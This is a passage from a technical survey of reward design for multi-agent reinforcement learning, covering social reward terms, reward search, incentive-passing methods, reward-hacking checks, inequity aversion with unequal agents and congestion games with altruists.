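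The 96% rate of harm to bystanders may not hold elsewhere, because all 110 layouts had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, including a user who began trapped in a corner. Yang and colleagues explain that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time. The simulated people also had fixed policies, so the bystander could not learn to avoid the assistant. The experiments do show that an assistant can harm a bystander even when the two people's goals don't conflict and the assistant is not mistaken about what the user wants.

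### Counting the bystander as well

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment prevented most of the harm in the 106 layouts, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to work only partly. In about half of the layouts, the bystander ended with slightly more empowerment than with an assistant acting at random (2.08% more on average). In the rest, the bystander had 0.59% less, which was not a statistically significant difference. The bystander also earned significantly more reward than when the assistant was rewarded only for the user's empowerment.

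The user earned significantly less (p < 0.001). In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant, but the user lost part of the benefit. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the designer's objective. A hospital robot assigned to a nurse should probably give up some speed to avoid trapping a patient, even if the nurse is its only official user.

Adding the two measures can still leave one person worse off. Suppose an action increases the number of squares the user can reach from 2 to 20 and reduces the bystander's from 20 to 4. The user gains 2.3 nats and the bystander loses 1.6, so the action raises the sum. A designer who wants to protect bystanders could instead set a minimum level of empowerment for each of them, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. Either method becomes harder with more people, because the assistant has to know what actions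 each person can take.

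## Choosing the term and its weight by search

Designers chose most of the terms described so far by hand. A program can do part of this work by training agents on many candidate rewards and keeping the reward whose agents do best on the designer's objective. This reward may differ from the objective itself, because a learner with limited abilities may do better on the objective when it trains on a different reward, and because in a game an agent's reward also affects how the other agents play.

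### Why the objective may be a poor training reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into an optimisation problem, which later work calls the optimal reward problem. A fitness function F, which plays the part of the designer's objective, scores an agent's whole history h, from its first untrained steps to the end of its life. The optimal reward is

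r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and the average E runs over the environments the agent may face. The search consists of two loops, one inside the other:

1. The outer loop proposes a reward.
2. The inner loop picks an environment at random, trains a new agent there on the proposed reward and records its history. It repeats this for several environments.
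3. The outer loop scores the histories with F, averages the scores and compares the result with those of other rewards.

Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry, and each meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 rewards they tested, all those that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. When the penalty was too large, agents drank often and ate too little.

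Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attributed such results to the agent's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it does not remember which corridors it has just searched.

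| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for worms only | 0.0086 |
| Also rewarded for actions it has not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has searched | 115.3 |

The designer wanted the bird to eat worms, but when it was rewarded only for eating them, it ate fewer than two in 200,000 steps. The added reward made up for much of the bird's missing memory. The bird does best if it never stops exploring, so fading out the added reward would ruin its performance.

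Sorg and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan. A redesigned reward did not help an agent that could not plan at all, or one that could plan at least eight steps, far enough to reach food from anywhere. It greatly helped agents between these extremes, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning did. They conjecture that an agent without limits needs no reward other than the objective.

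The conjecture concerns a single agent. Better learning algorithms may make some added rewards unnecessary, but even perfect players defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a social term is still needed there.

Finding a better reward may also take more computation than the improvement justifies. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) call the result weak mitigation if a better reward exists, and strong mitigation if an agent still gains after using part of its computing time to find one. They achieved strong mitigation with two-agent teams in two simple games. Each agent adjusted its own reward while it acted, and the teams did better than those that used all their computing time to plan for the shared objective. The search takes much more computation with deep networks, because each candidate reward usually needs its own training run. For example,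 testing 20 weights with five runs each takes 100 runs.

### Gaining by wanting something else

In a game, a player can earn more by having preferences that differ from its own payoff. Economists study this as strategic delegation. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16.

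One owner now hands the decision to a manager who is rewarded for profit plus 3 per unit sold. The manager produces 6, the rival's best reply is to cut production to 3, and the owner's profit rises to 18 before the manager's pay. The gain depends entirely on the rival cutting back. If it had kept producing 4, the manager would have produced 5.5 and the firm would have earned only 13.75.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player through its effect on opponents. Evolution that favours higher payoffs therefore does not eliminate such distortions.

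The theorem does not guarantee that the distortion will benefit the other agents or the group as a whole. In the example, the rival's profit falls from 16 to 9 and the total from 32 to 27. If both owners use managers and each sets the best bonus against the other's, both bonuses settle at 2.4 and each firm earns 11.52, less than the 16 it would earn if neither used a manager. A search that scores each agent's reward by that agent's own return can also leave every agent worse off, so the designer has to decide whether to use the agent's return or the group's.

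### Evolving a social term

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, compared the two kinds of score in Cleanup and Harvest. Their social term is the output of a reward network, a small neural network with 14 parameters that takes in the smoothed recent rewards of all five players. Reinforcement learning trains the policies, while evolution adjusts the reward networks more slowly by copying the more successful ones and making small random changes.

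The researchers trained a population of 50 policies in groups of five. Policies always competed on their own extrinsic return, but the researchers varied how they selected the reward networks and which agents played together.

| Reward network | Selected on | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | Collective return of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | – | Similar agents together | No better |
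| One per agent | Agent's own return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Agent's own return | Similar agents together | Very high in both |
| Same one for all five | Group's return | Random | As high as in the row above |

With random groups and individual selection, free riders benefit from any cooperator they meet, so evolution does little to preserve cooperative reward networks. Grouping similar agents lets cooperators benefit from one another's work, but it requires a measure of how cooperative each agent is. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how much they had cleaned. In Harvest, they ranked them by how far their return fell below the group's average, so an agent that was merely bad at picking apples could rank as cooperative.

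Sharing one reward network avoids the ranking and did as well as hand-set inequity aversion. Wang and colleagues introduced the sharing and the group score together, so the experiment does not establish which one made the difference. They also gave every agent exact knowledge of the others' rewards.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up close to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple rule that treats other agents' rewards as good. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed a reason to stop others from picking too much. This fits the earlier finding that guilt helped in one game and envy in the other.

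A second version of the network used each agent's predicted future return instead of its recent rewards. It did worse and was less stable, probably because the predictions are poor early in training.

### Letting agents pay one another

Agents can also change one another's rewards directly. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work on gifting by Lupu and Precup, who gave agents an extra action that sends a reward of 1 to another agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles such gifts badly because the giver's algorithm counts benefits within the same episode, while the recipient's behaviour changes only after it has learned from the gift, often over many episodes.

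*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* introduced a method, LIO, in which the giver looks ahead to what the recipient will learn. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which observes what the others do and decides how much to pay each of them. A round of training has four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it.
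2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

In symbols, agent j's policy has parameters θⱼ, which become θ̂ⱼ after the update in step 2:

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β × ∂(j's extrinsic return + payments to j)/∂θⱼ

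The learning rate β sets the size of the update. Agent i's incentive function has parameters ηᵢ. In step 4, agent i moves them in the direction

Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ) − α × ∂Lᵢ/∂ηᵢ

The first factor is the effect of the rewards that i gives on what j learns. The second is the effect of j's new policy on Jᵢ, agent i's extrinsic return. Lᵢ is the total reward that i gave, and α sets how heavily that total is penalized.

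Suppose agent j pulls a lever half the time. Each pull lowers j's reward by 1 and raises i's by 10. With a one-parameter policy and β = 1, j's next update lowers the probability of pulling to 0.44 if i gives j nothing, and raises it to 0.56 if i gives j a reward of 2 per pull. These rewards total 1 on average and increase i's expected reward in the next episode by about 1.2, so with α = 1 they are worth giving.

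With β = 0.1, the same payments bring in only 0.12, so LIO would cut them, even though many such updates would eventually make j pull almost every time. The researchers acknowledge that the cost can drive payments to zero before their effect becomes measurable.

They tested LIO in small versions of Escape Room, the lever game that Mohamed and colleagues also used. The best possible total was 9 with two agents and 8 with three, and LIO came close to both. Ordinary learners had negative totals, and learners with a gift action succeeded only in some runs. In Cleanup, with two agents on small maps, one learned to clean, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair did better than inequity-averse agents and nearly as well as a single program trained to control both agents for their joint reward.

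### Whose objective the recipient serves

In LIO, each agent's incentive function learns only from that agent's own extrinsic return. The recipient trains on the incentives as if they were part of its task, and it cannot refuse them. To the extent that the incentives outweigh the recipient's extrinsic reward, the recipient serves the giver's objective. In Cleanup this also served the group, because the giver needed a clean river.

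The researchers tested LIO in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −2. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate. But when a LIO agent played an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. The learner's extrinsic reward was then close to −3 per round, worse than the −2 from mutual defection. The pair's total was about −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection, so a designer who looked only at the total would see an improvement. The researchers leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

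LIO also creates extra reward. It counts the reward an agent gives away against that agent when training its incentive function, but does not deduct it from the reward that trains the agent's policy. Gemp and colleagues object that such methods do not explain where the extra reward would come from.

In D3C, agents can only divide up existing rewards. Each agent decides what share of its extrinsic reward goes to each member of the group, including itself, and its shares add up to 1. If an agent keeps 90% and gives a neighbour 10%, eating an apple worth 1 adds 0.9 to its own training reward and 0.1 to the neighbour's. This gives the neighbour a reason to help the agent. The group's total training reward always equals its total extrinsic reward, so it cannot appear to improve merely by inflating its training rewards.

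Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward, then tries a small random change in its shares for a while. If its return falls, it moves its shares in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Gemp and colleagues derived this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. They estimate the bound only around the policies the agents are currently learning, because computing the price of anarchy itself is impractical in large games.

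One test of D3C was a traffic problem with four drivers, who each need 65 minutes if they split evenly between two routes. A new shortcut is always quicker for any one driver, but when all four take it, the trip lasts 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C agents came close to 65. In Cleanup, agents trained on the group's total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. They also earned more than selfish learners, individually and as a group. In a coin-collecting game, D3C agents came close to full cooperation but sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while.

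### How well a tuned weight transfers

Most published weights come from simpler searches. Hughes and colleagues found their weights for inequity aversion by grid search, trying combinations from a fixed list. The developers of OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game Dota 2, changed the weight by hand during training. According to Gemp and colleagues, an agent's own reward made up 76% of the mix at first, and all five agents' rewards counted equally by the end.

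The best weight can change with small changes to a game. *Emerging Social Awareness*, by Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, studied two agents that forage on the same small map. Two social terms reward the agent that ate last for leaving food alone and penalise it for eating again. The "private" term applies whether or not the other agent is there, and the "witnessed" term only when the other agent is there and trying to eat. The researchers searched for the weights that gave the pair the highest total extrinsic reward.

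| Scenario | Best weights: extrinsic, witnessed, private | Total with best weights | Total with extrinsic reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,356 | −4,030 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 13,970 | 13,629 |
| One source, one agent stronger | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019 | 442 |

The witnessed term's weight, relative to that of the extrinsic reward, is four times as large in the second and third scenarios as in the first. But Sequeira and colleagues did not try one scenario's weights in another, so the table does not show how much a wrong weight would lower the total. With two food sources, even the best weights raised the total by only 2.5%, so many other weights may have done almost as well.

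The weight needed can also depend on the number of agents. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 2 apples and produces 4 for the others to share. If the social term is the others' average reward, the average rises by 1 in a group of five, and cleaning increases the agent's combined reward when the weight is above 2. In a group of ten, the average rises by only 0.44, and the weight has to be above 4.5. A weight of 3 therefore encourages cleaning in the smaller group but not in the larger one. If the term were the others' total reward, the threshold would be 0.5 in both groups.

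A weight can also fit one learning algorithm and not another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues ranked thousands of rewards for a single agent in the food-and-water game. When they changed the algorithm, learning rate or discount factor, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. They also asked 30 experts to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the game. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the intended task. In a group of learning agents, a weight can also be overfitted to particular partners.

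Reward weights tuned in one environment sometimes work in another. Sorg and colleagues tuned rewards for an agent whose model of the world was wrong in one part of the map, so it did better by avoiding that part. With weights tuned for a map with a dark room, the agent earned 0.078 per step on a map with a strong fan. This was almost as much as with weights tuned for that map (0.081) and far more than with the objective alone (0.034). The agent had the same weakness on both maps, and the reward compensated for it in the same way. For a social term, the comparable condition would be a similar temptation to defect in both environments.

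### What to report from a sweep

A sweep trains agents at a series of weights and compares the results. The best weight may lie in a narrow range, as it did for the thirst penalty, so a report should include the results for every weight tried. If neighbouring weights do almost as well as the best one, a small change in the game is less likely to spoil the result. The sweep should also include a weight of zero, with as much tuning as the other weights. Singh and colleagues, for example, tried several learning and exploration rates for each reward and used the best combination.

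The designer should also retest the winning weight in new training runs, because the best score in a large search is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 weights are equally good, with an average return of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs. If each gets one run, the highest return will be about 119 on average. Gemp and colleagues avoided this problem in Coins and Cleanup by using five runs to choose their settings and reporting results from ten others. A designer who expects the game to vary should also hold back some maps, group sizes and partners for the final test.

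The choice of score matters as much as the number of runs. In the comparison by Mohamed and colleagues, a search scored on collective return in Cleanup would choose the bonus for others' average reward over inequity aversion, even though the bonus left the poorest agent with nothing. A designer who cares about the poorest agent has to include its return in the score or reject any weight that leaves it below some minimum, because reporting equality after the search does not change which weight is chosen.

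Even a good score reflects only the situations that occur during the search. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* tested the apple collector's payments on scripted partners. Partway through training, the collector paid much more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it also paid for misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing, so training no longer penalised paying for them. The pair's return stayed high, but a new partner could have earned payments without cleaning anything.

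## Testing whether the term has distorted the objective

A social term can do well on the maps and partners used to choose it and still lead agents away from the designer's objective elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of this failure, reward hacking, in 2022. Write J(π) for how well a policy π meets the designer's objective, and T(π) for its expected training return. The training reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

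T(π′) > T(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

Replacing π with π′ then looks like progress in training but makes the outcome worse. In a group, π stands for all the agents' policies, and each agent has its own T.

This definition alone does not separate good terms from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that if agents may choose their actions with any probabilities, a training reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the objective does, or if either the reward or the objective ranks all policies equally. Almost every social term can therefore be hacked by some policies, and the designer has to find out whether training leads to them.

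The simplest record to keep is a plot with two curves, which Knox recommends in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*: the return with added rewards and the return without them. For a social term, the second curve should show the designer's objective, such as the collective return, because an agent that does its share may earn less itself. If the training return keeps rising while the objective falls, the term is distorting what the agents learn. Knox also advises against discounting when evaluating episodes that end. If an orchard died halfway through a 1,000-step episode, a discounted score would barely change.

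### Unequal agents

Unequal agents make a good first test, because the designer can begin it on paper and because a failure may mean that the term compares the wrong quantities. Demir and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which prisoner B has an earlier conviction and always serves five extra years. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
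|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| A defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Defecting still saves either prisoner one year, whatever the other does. But B is now behind A in all four outcomes, so under inequity aversion B receives only the envy penalty and A only the guilt penalty. If A cooperates, B gets −6 − 5α for cooperating and −5 − 2α for defecting. Envy therefore raises B's gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, and the gain is the same if A defects. Without the extra years, defecting against a cooperator would have put B ahead and given it a guilt penalty of 3β, so the same formula would have discouraged defection.

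Guilt works as intended for A. If B cooperates, A gets −1 − 5β for cooperating and 0 − 8β for defecting, so cooperating is better when β is above 1/3. The threshold is the same if B defects. Above it, A cooperates and B defects, the outcome with the smallest gap between their sentences. They serve eight years in total, one more than if both had cooperated.

Demir and colleagues then trained agents in unequal versions of Harvest and Coins. In Coins, two agents of different colours share a small grid where coins of both colours appear. An agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents that pick up everything take the other's colour half the time, so each coin adds an average of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 to their combined reward.

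| Game | Unequal rewards | Unequal abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, 2 agents | One earns 0.5 per coin and loses 1 when the other takes its coin. The other earns 1.5 and loses 3. | When one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for the next 25 steps. |
| Harvest, 10 agents | Five earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5. | Five have a wider beam, which removes its targets for 25 steps. |

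In Harvest with unequal rewards, inequity aversion led the low-reward agents to stop moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The high-reward agents scored well on sustainability, so a designer who checked only that score would have missed the failure.

Demir and colleagues attribute the agents' stopping to the large penalty for falling behind, but standing still is not the best response under the formula. With their α of 3, a low-reward agent well behind all five high-reward agents earns 0.5 by eating an apple and also cuts its penalty by about 3/9 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.83. More probably, the penalty depended so much on what the others ate that the agent could not learn the effect of its own actions. A designer can check this by scripting one low-reward agent to pick apples. If its training return is higher than that of the agents standing still, the learning has failed,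 and if it is lower, the reward itself favours standing still.

SVO with a target of 45° failed differently. If all ten agents pick the same number of apples, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65° and a high-reward agent's is about 32°, so both kinds are penalized even though they behave identically. In training, both kinds hit others with the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were singling them out to narrow the gap in rewards, since at the settings used, an agent's smoothed reward fades by 94% during the 25 steps it is away. The evidence is indirect, because high-reward agents may also have spent more time where beams were common. A log of who hit whom would show whether low-reward agents singled them out.

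In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though it worked less well for the high-reward agent. SVO did only slightly better than selfish learning. Inequality does not fully explain SVO's weak results, because it did worse than inequity aversion even when the agents were equal.

Unequal abilities also caused problems. In Harvest, inequity aversion improved on selfish learning but widened the gap between agents with wide beams and the rest. In Coins, a rule that seemed to favour one agent handicapped it when the agents were selfish learners. After the favoured agent took its partner's coin, only coins of the favoured agent's colour appeared for a while. The partner took most of them, and each one it took reduced the favoured agent's reward by 2, so the favoured agent ended up earning less. A designer should therefore measure which agents are better off rather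 than infer it from the rules.

### Correcting the comparison

Demir and colleagues propose three corrections to both terms:

1. **Compare each agent with its own range.** The program takes an agent's smoothed reward, subtracts the lowest value it has had so far, and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest values. The result lies between 0 and 1.
2. **Give each agent its own weight.** Agents whose actions have larger effects get a larger social term.
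3. **Use local information.** An agent learns the current standing of any agent it can see. For the others, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent in view.

In the prisoners' game, the first correction puts mutual cooperation at 0.67 for both players. If B exploits A, B is at 1 and A is at 0, so B now incurs a guilt penalty of β for defecting against a cooperator. B does better by cooperating with a cooperator when β is above 1. Rescaling also divides each gap by three in this game, so a weight tuned on the raw payoffs would be too small.

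With all three corrections, inequity-averse agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own colour. In Harvest, the low-reward agents resumed picking apples, and the groups had higher returns and sustainability than with the original terms. Under SVO, the difference in time spent out of the game disappeared. The corrections also closed the gap between agents with wide and ordinary beams.

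Demir and colleagues tested the corrections only together, so it isn't clear which one was responsible for the results. They also set the agents' weights by hand. In the corrected version of inequity aversion, every agent's weight was at least 4 times the original, and one in Coins was 13.5 times. Some increase was needed to offset the rescaling, but the tests don't separate the effect of larger weights from that of fairer comparisons.

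One weakness of the first correction is that it bases the range on what an agent has earned, which may differ from what it could earn. If others have always kept an agent away from the apples, the top of its range will be low, and it will seem to be doing well whenever it gets a little.

### Comparing rankings of outcomes

The calculation for the two prisoners compares the training reward's ranking with the designer's. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) include this check among eight sanity checks for rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine published rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return. This happens easily. For example, if a reward gives 1 for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash, driving four stretches and then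 crashing earns 3, while staying parked earns 0.

A useful test for envy compares two outcomes, where everyone earns more in the second but one agent gains less than the others. Suppose all agents earn 10 in the first outcome, and in the second, one agent earns 20 and the rest earn 30. If α is 2 and the penalty applies to total earnings, that agent's training reward is 10 in the first outcome and 20 − 2 × 10 = 0 in the second, so its reward is higher in the outcome where everyone earns less.

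With more outcomes, the designer can summarise the agreement in one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to compare pairs of outcomes and then check how the reward ranks the same pairs. Their score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person's ranking and the reward's ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y those tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping does not change the score, provided all the outcomes being compared start from the same situations.

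Suppose the designer of the prisoners' game wants the fewest total years in prison. Mutual cooperation is best, mutual defection is worst, and the two mixed outcomes tie. With a β of 0.5, A's training reward gives the same ranking and scores 1. With an α of 1, B's training reward orders three pairs of outcomes as the designer does, reverses two and breaks the tie, for a score of 1/√30, or about 0.18. The designer therefore has to calculate a score for each agent, because one formula can preserve the designer's ranking for one agent but not the other.

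B's score would also be 0.18 without the social term. Envy makes defecting more attractive to B but does not change the order of the four outcomes, so the score does not reflect the harm. Another check by Knox and colleagues can detect it by finding how likely success must be before the reward favours a gamble over a safe outcome. Without envy, B would give up mutual cooperation for a gamble between exploiting A and being exploited only if its chance of exploiting A were above 2/3. With an α of 1, the threshold falls to 5/9. The designer would refuse the gamble at any odds because both outcomes add a year to the total.

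Applied to driving, this check exposed all nine rewards. Each would approve of a car that crashes more often than Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

Muslimani and colleagues tested their score with 11 practitioners, who chose between rewards for the food-and-water game. Access to the score increased their rate of choosing rewards that produced good policies by 41%. The study was small and used a single-agent game, and nobody has shown a similar benefit for social terms.

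### Checking how the reward came about

Knox and colleagues' other six checks also apply to social terms:

- **Hints mixed with goals.** Of 19 papers on driving, 13 clearly rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as results. None of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined closely kept the two apart. Rewards for influence or cleaning are also rewards for a means, so a designer should record them separately.
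- **Loopholes.** The designer takes an episode with bad behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and recalculates the training return. If the return falls, the reward encourages the behaviour. In Harvest, the designer could replay an episode without one agent's beam.
- **Missing outcomes.** A reward is indifferent to whatever it leaves out, such as a bystander who loses control over what happens next.
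- **Double counting.** Envy and a 45° SVO target both penalise an agent for being behind, so using both gives that gap extra weight.
- **Tuning by trial and error.** All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well.
- **Incomplete descriptions.** Only one of ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

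Adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well can hide a flaw that appears in a harder setting. In the food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues, 25 of the 30 experts' rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The main cause was that most experts judged how good each state was without adding up the reward over time. One expert gave 0.3 for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, which made drinking for ever the best policy.

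A designer can misjudge a social term by looking only at its size at a single step. Adding up the term over a few scripted episodes, such as one where an agent always cleans and one where it never does, shows what the agent would gain overall.

Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error tuning of an added reward that only helps an agent learn, because the task definition stays the same. A social term often has to change which policies are best, so it does not fully fit this exception. The designer therefore needs a measure of the objective that stays fixed while the term changes.

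### When altruism makes the outcome worse

Even if each agent's training reward ranks outcomes exactly as the designer does, the group can remain in a bad equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies players who each minimise their own cost plus λ times everyone else's, where λ ranges from 0 (selfish) to 1 (fully altruistic). In a linear congestion game, each player chooses a set of roads, and the cost of using a road rises in proportion to its number of users, possibly with a fixed amount added. The table gives upper limits on the players' total cost, as a multiple of the lowest possible total.

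| Game and equilibrium | Limit | Selfish (λ = 0) | Fully altruistic (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion, worst equilibrium | (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, best equilibrium | 2/(1 + λ) | 2 | 1 |
| Each player picks one road from the same list, worst equilibrium without randomness | 4/(3 + λ) | 1.33 | 1 |
| n players share the cost of facilities, worst equilibrium | n/(1 − λ) | n | No limit |

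Altruism lowers the limit for the best equilibrium in linear congestion games but raises it for the worst. An example from the paper explains why. Three drivers each have a direct route and a detour. There are three A roads, where each user's cost is twice the number of users, and three B roads, where it equals the number of users. (These are the costs for λ = 1.)

| Driver | Direct route | Detour |
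|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three drivers go direct, nobody shares a road, so each driver's total is 2 + 1 = 3 and the group's total is 9. If all three take their detours, every A road has two users, so each driver's total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the group's total is 27.

Suppose all three drivers are on their detours and driver 1 considers its direct route. Its own cost would fall from 9 to 8, so a selfish driver would switch. The others would then gain from switching too, and all three would end up on their direct routes. But when driver 1 switches alone, the combined cost to the other two rises by 1. A fully altruistic driver gives that increase the same weight as its own saving, so it has no reason to switch, and all three can stay on their detours at three times the lowest cost.

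These limits describe the worst game of each kind, and learning agents may never reach its worst equilibrium. But the limits do make one good training run weak evidence. A designer should start some runs with agents that already behave badly, such as by taking the detour, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Mixing altruistic and selfish agents creates a different risk. According to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013), earlier work found that with infinitely many small players, the worst equilibrium improves as the players become more altruistic. But *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers a mix of altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and selfish traffic, such as human commuters. In the worst case, the mix causes more congestion than if everyone were selfish.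 The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. It also grows when congestion raises travel times more steeply.

Brown's result covers the worst case in series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) works out when altruists are guaranteed to reduce total congestion in such networks. For learning agents, the corresponding test is to give the social term to none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the group, and compare the collective return. If the return is lowest at an intermediate share, introducing these agents gradually could do harm even if replacing the whole group would help.

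### Unfamiliar partners

Agents trained together may cooperate only because they have adapted to one another. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games released in 2021, tests for this by placing trained agents in a game with a background population they never met in training. The agents being tested are either the majority, with a few strangers among them, or a minority visiting a group of strangers. Their score is their own average return.

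That score needs careful interpretation in a social dilemma. The table gives payoffs for ten rounds of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round), with the host's payoff in brackets. A player that copies cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move.

| Visitor | Host always cooperates | Host copies | Host always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 (30) | 30 (30) | 0 (50) |
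| Copies | 30 (30) | 30 (30) | 9 (14) |
| Always defects | 50 (0) | 14 (9) | 10 (10) |

If the designer averages the visitor's payoff over the three hosts, the defector comes first with 24.7, followed by the copier with 23 and the cooperator with 20. If the designer adds the host's payoff, the cooperator comes first with 56.7, because a host that exploits the cooperator gains more than the cooperator loses. Neither average shows that only the copier does well with both cooperative hosts and limits its losses against the third. A different mix of hosts would also change the order.

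The designer should report visitors' and hosts' returns separately for each kind of host. If the visitors earn much less than selfish agents would with the same hosts, the term has made them easy to exploit. If the hosts earn less than they did before the visitors came, the visitors' cooperation does not extend to strangers.

Agents with social terms can fail in the first way. In Madhushani and colleagues' study, agents with high SVO targets learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma whatever their partner did, like the visitor in the top row. Guilt also makes agents exploitable. Demir and colleagues built their games with Melting Pot's software but tested each group only among its own members, so their corrections may have restored cooperation that depends on familiar partners.

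The agents that the designer keeps out of training for this test should include some that exploit cooperators, some that respond to how others treat them, and some with different rewards or abilities.

### People as partners

People may judge an agent by more than the points they earn with it. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play Coins with agents trained with SVO targets of 0° (selfish) or 45°. In training, the selfish agents never learned to avoid the other player's coins, so their collective return stayed around zero. The 45° agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided the other player's coins and earned much more as a pair.

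Each kind of agent also came in a clumsy version, which replaced half its moves with random ones. This let the researchers vary how well an agent played separately from how selfish it was. They ran three studies:

| Study | People | Payoffs | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Ordinary | Played with all four agents and said which they preferred |
| 2 | 99 | 2 higher for both players each time someone takes a coin, so nobody loses points | The same |
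| 3 | 301 | As in study 2 | Played with one agent, then chose to play again with it or alone |

People earned money for their points. After each episode, they rated the agent's warmth (how warm and well-intentioned it seemed) and competence. In all three studies, they judged the 45° agents to be much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents to be more competent than the clumsy ones. In the first two studies, they also compared agents and preferred the 45° ones.

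These ratings predicted people's preferences better than their scores did. In study 3, where people chose whether to play with the same agent again, the ratings explained about 24% of the variation in their choices, and their scores explained about 10%. People were more likely to choose an agent again if they rated it as warmer (odds ratio 2.1), but perceived competence had no significant effect.

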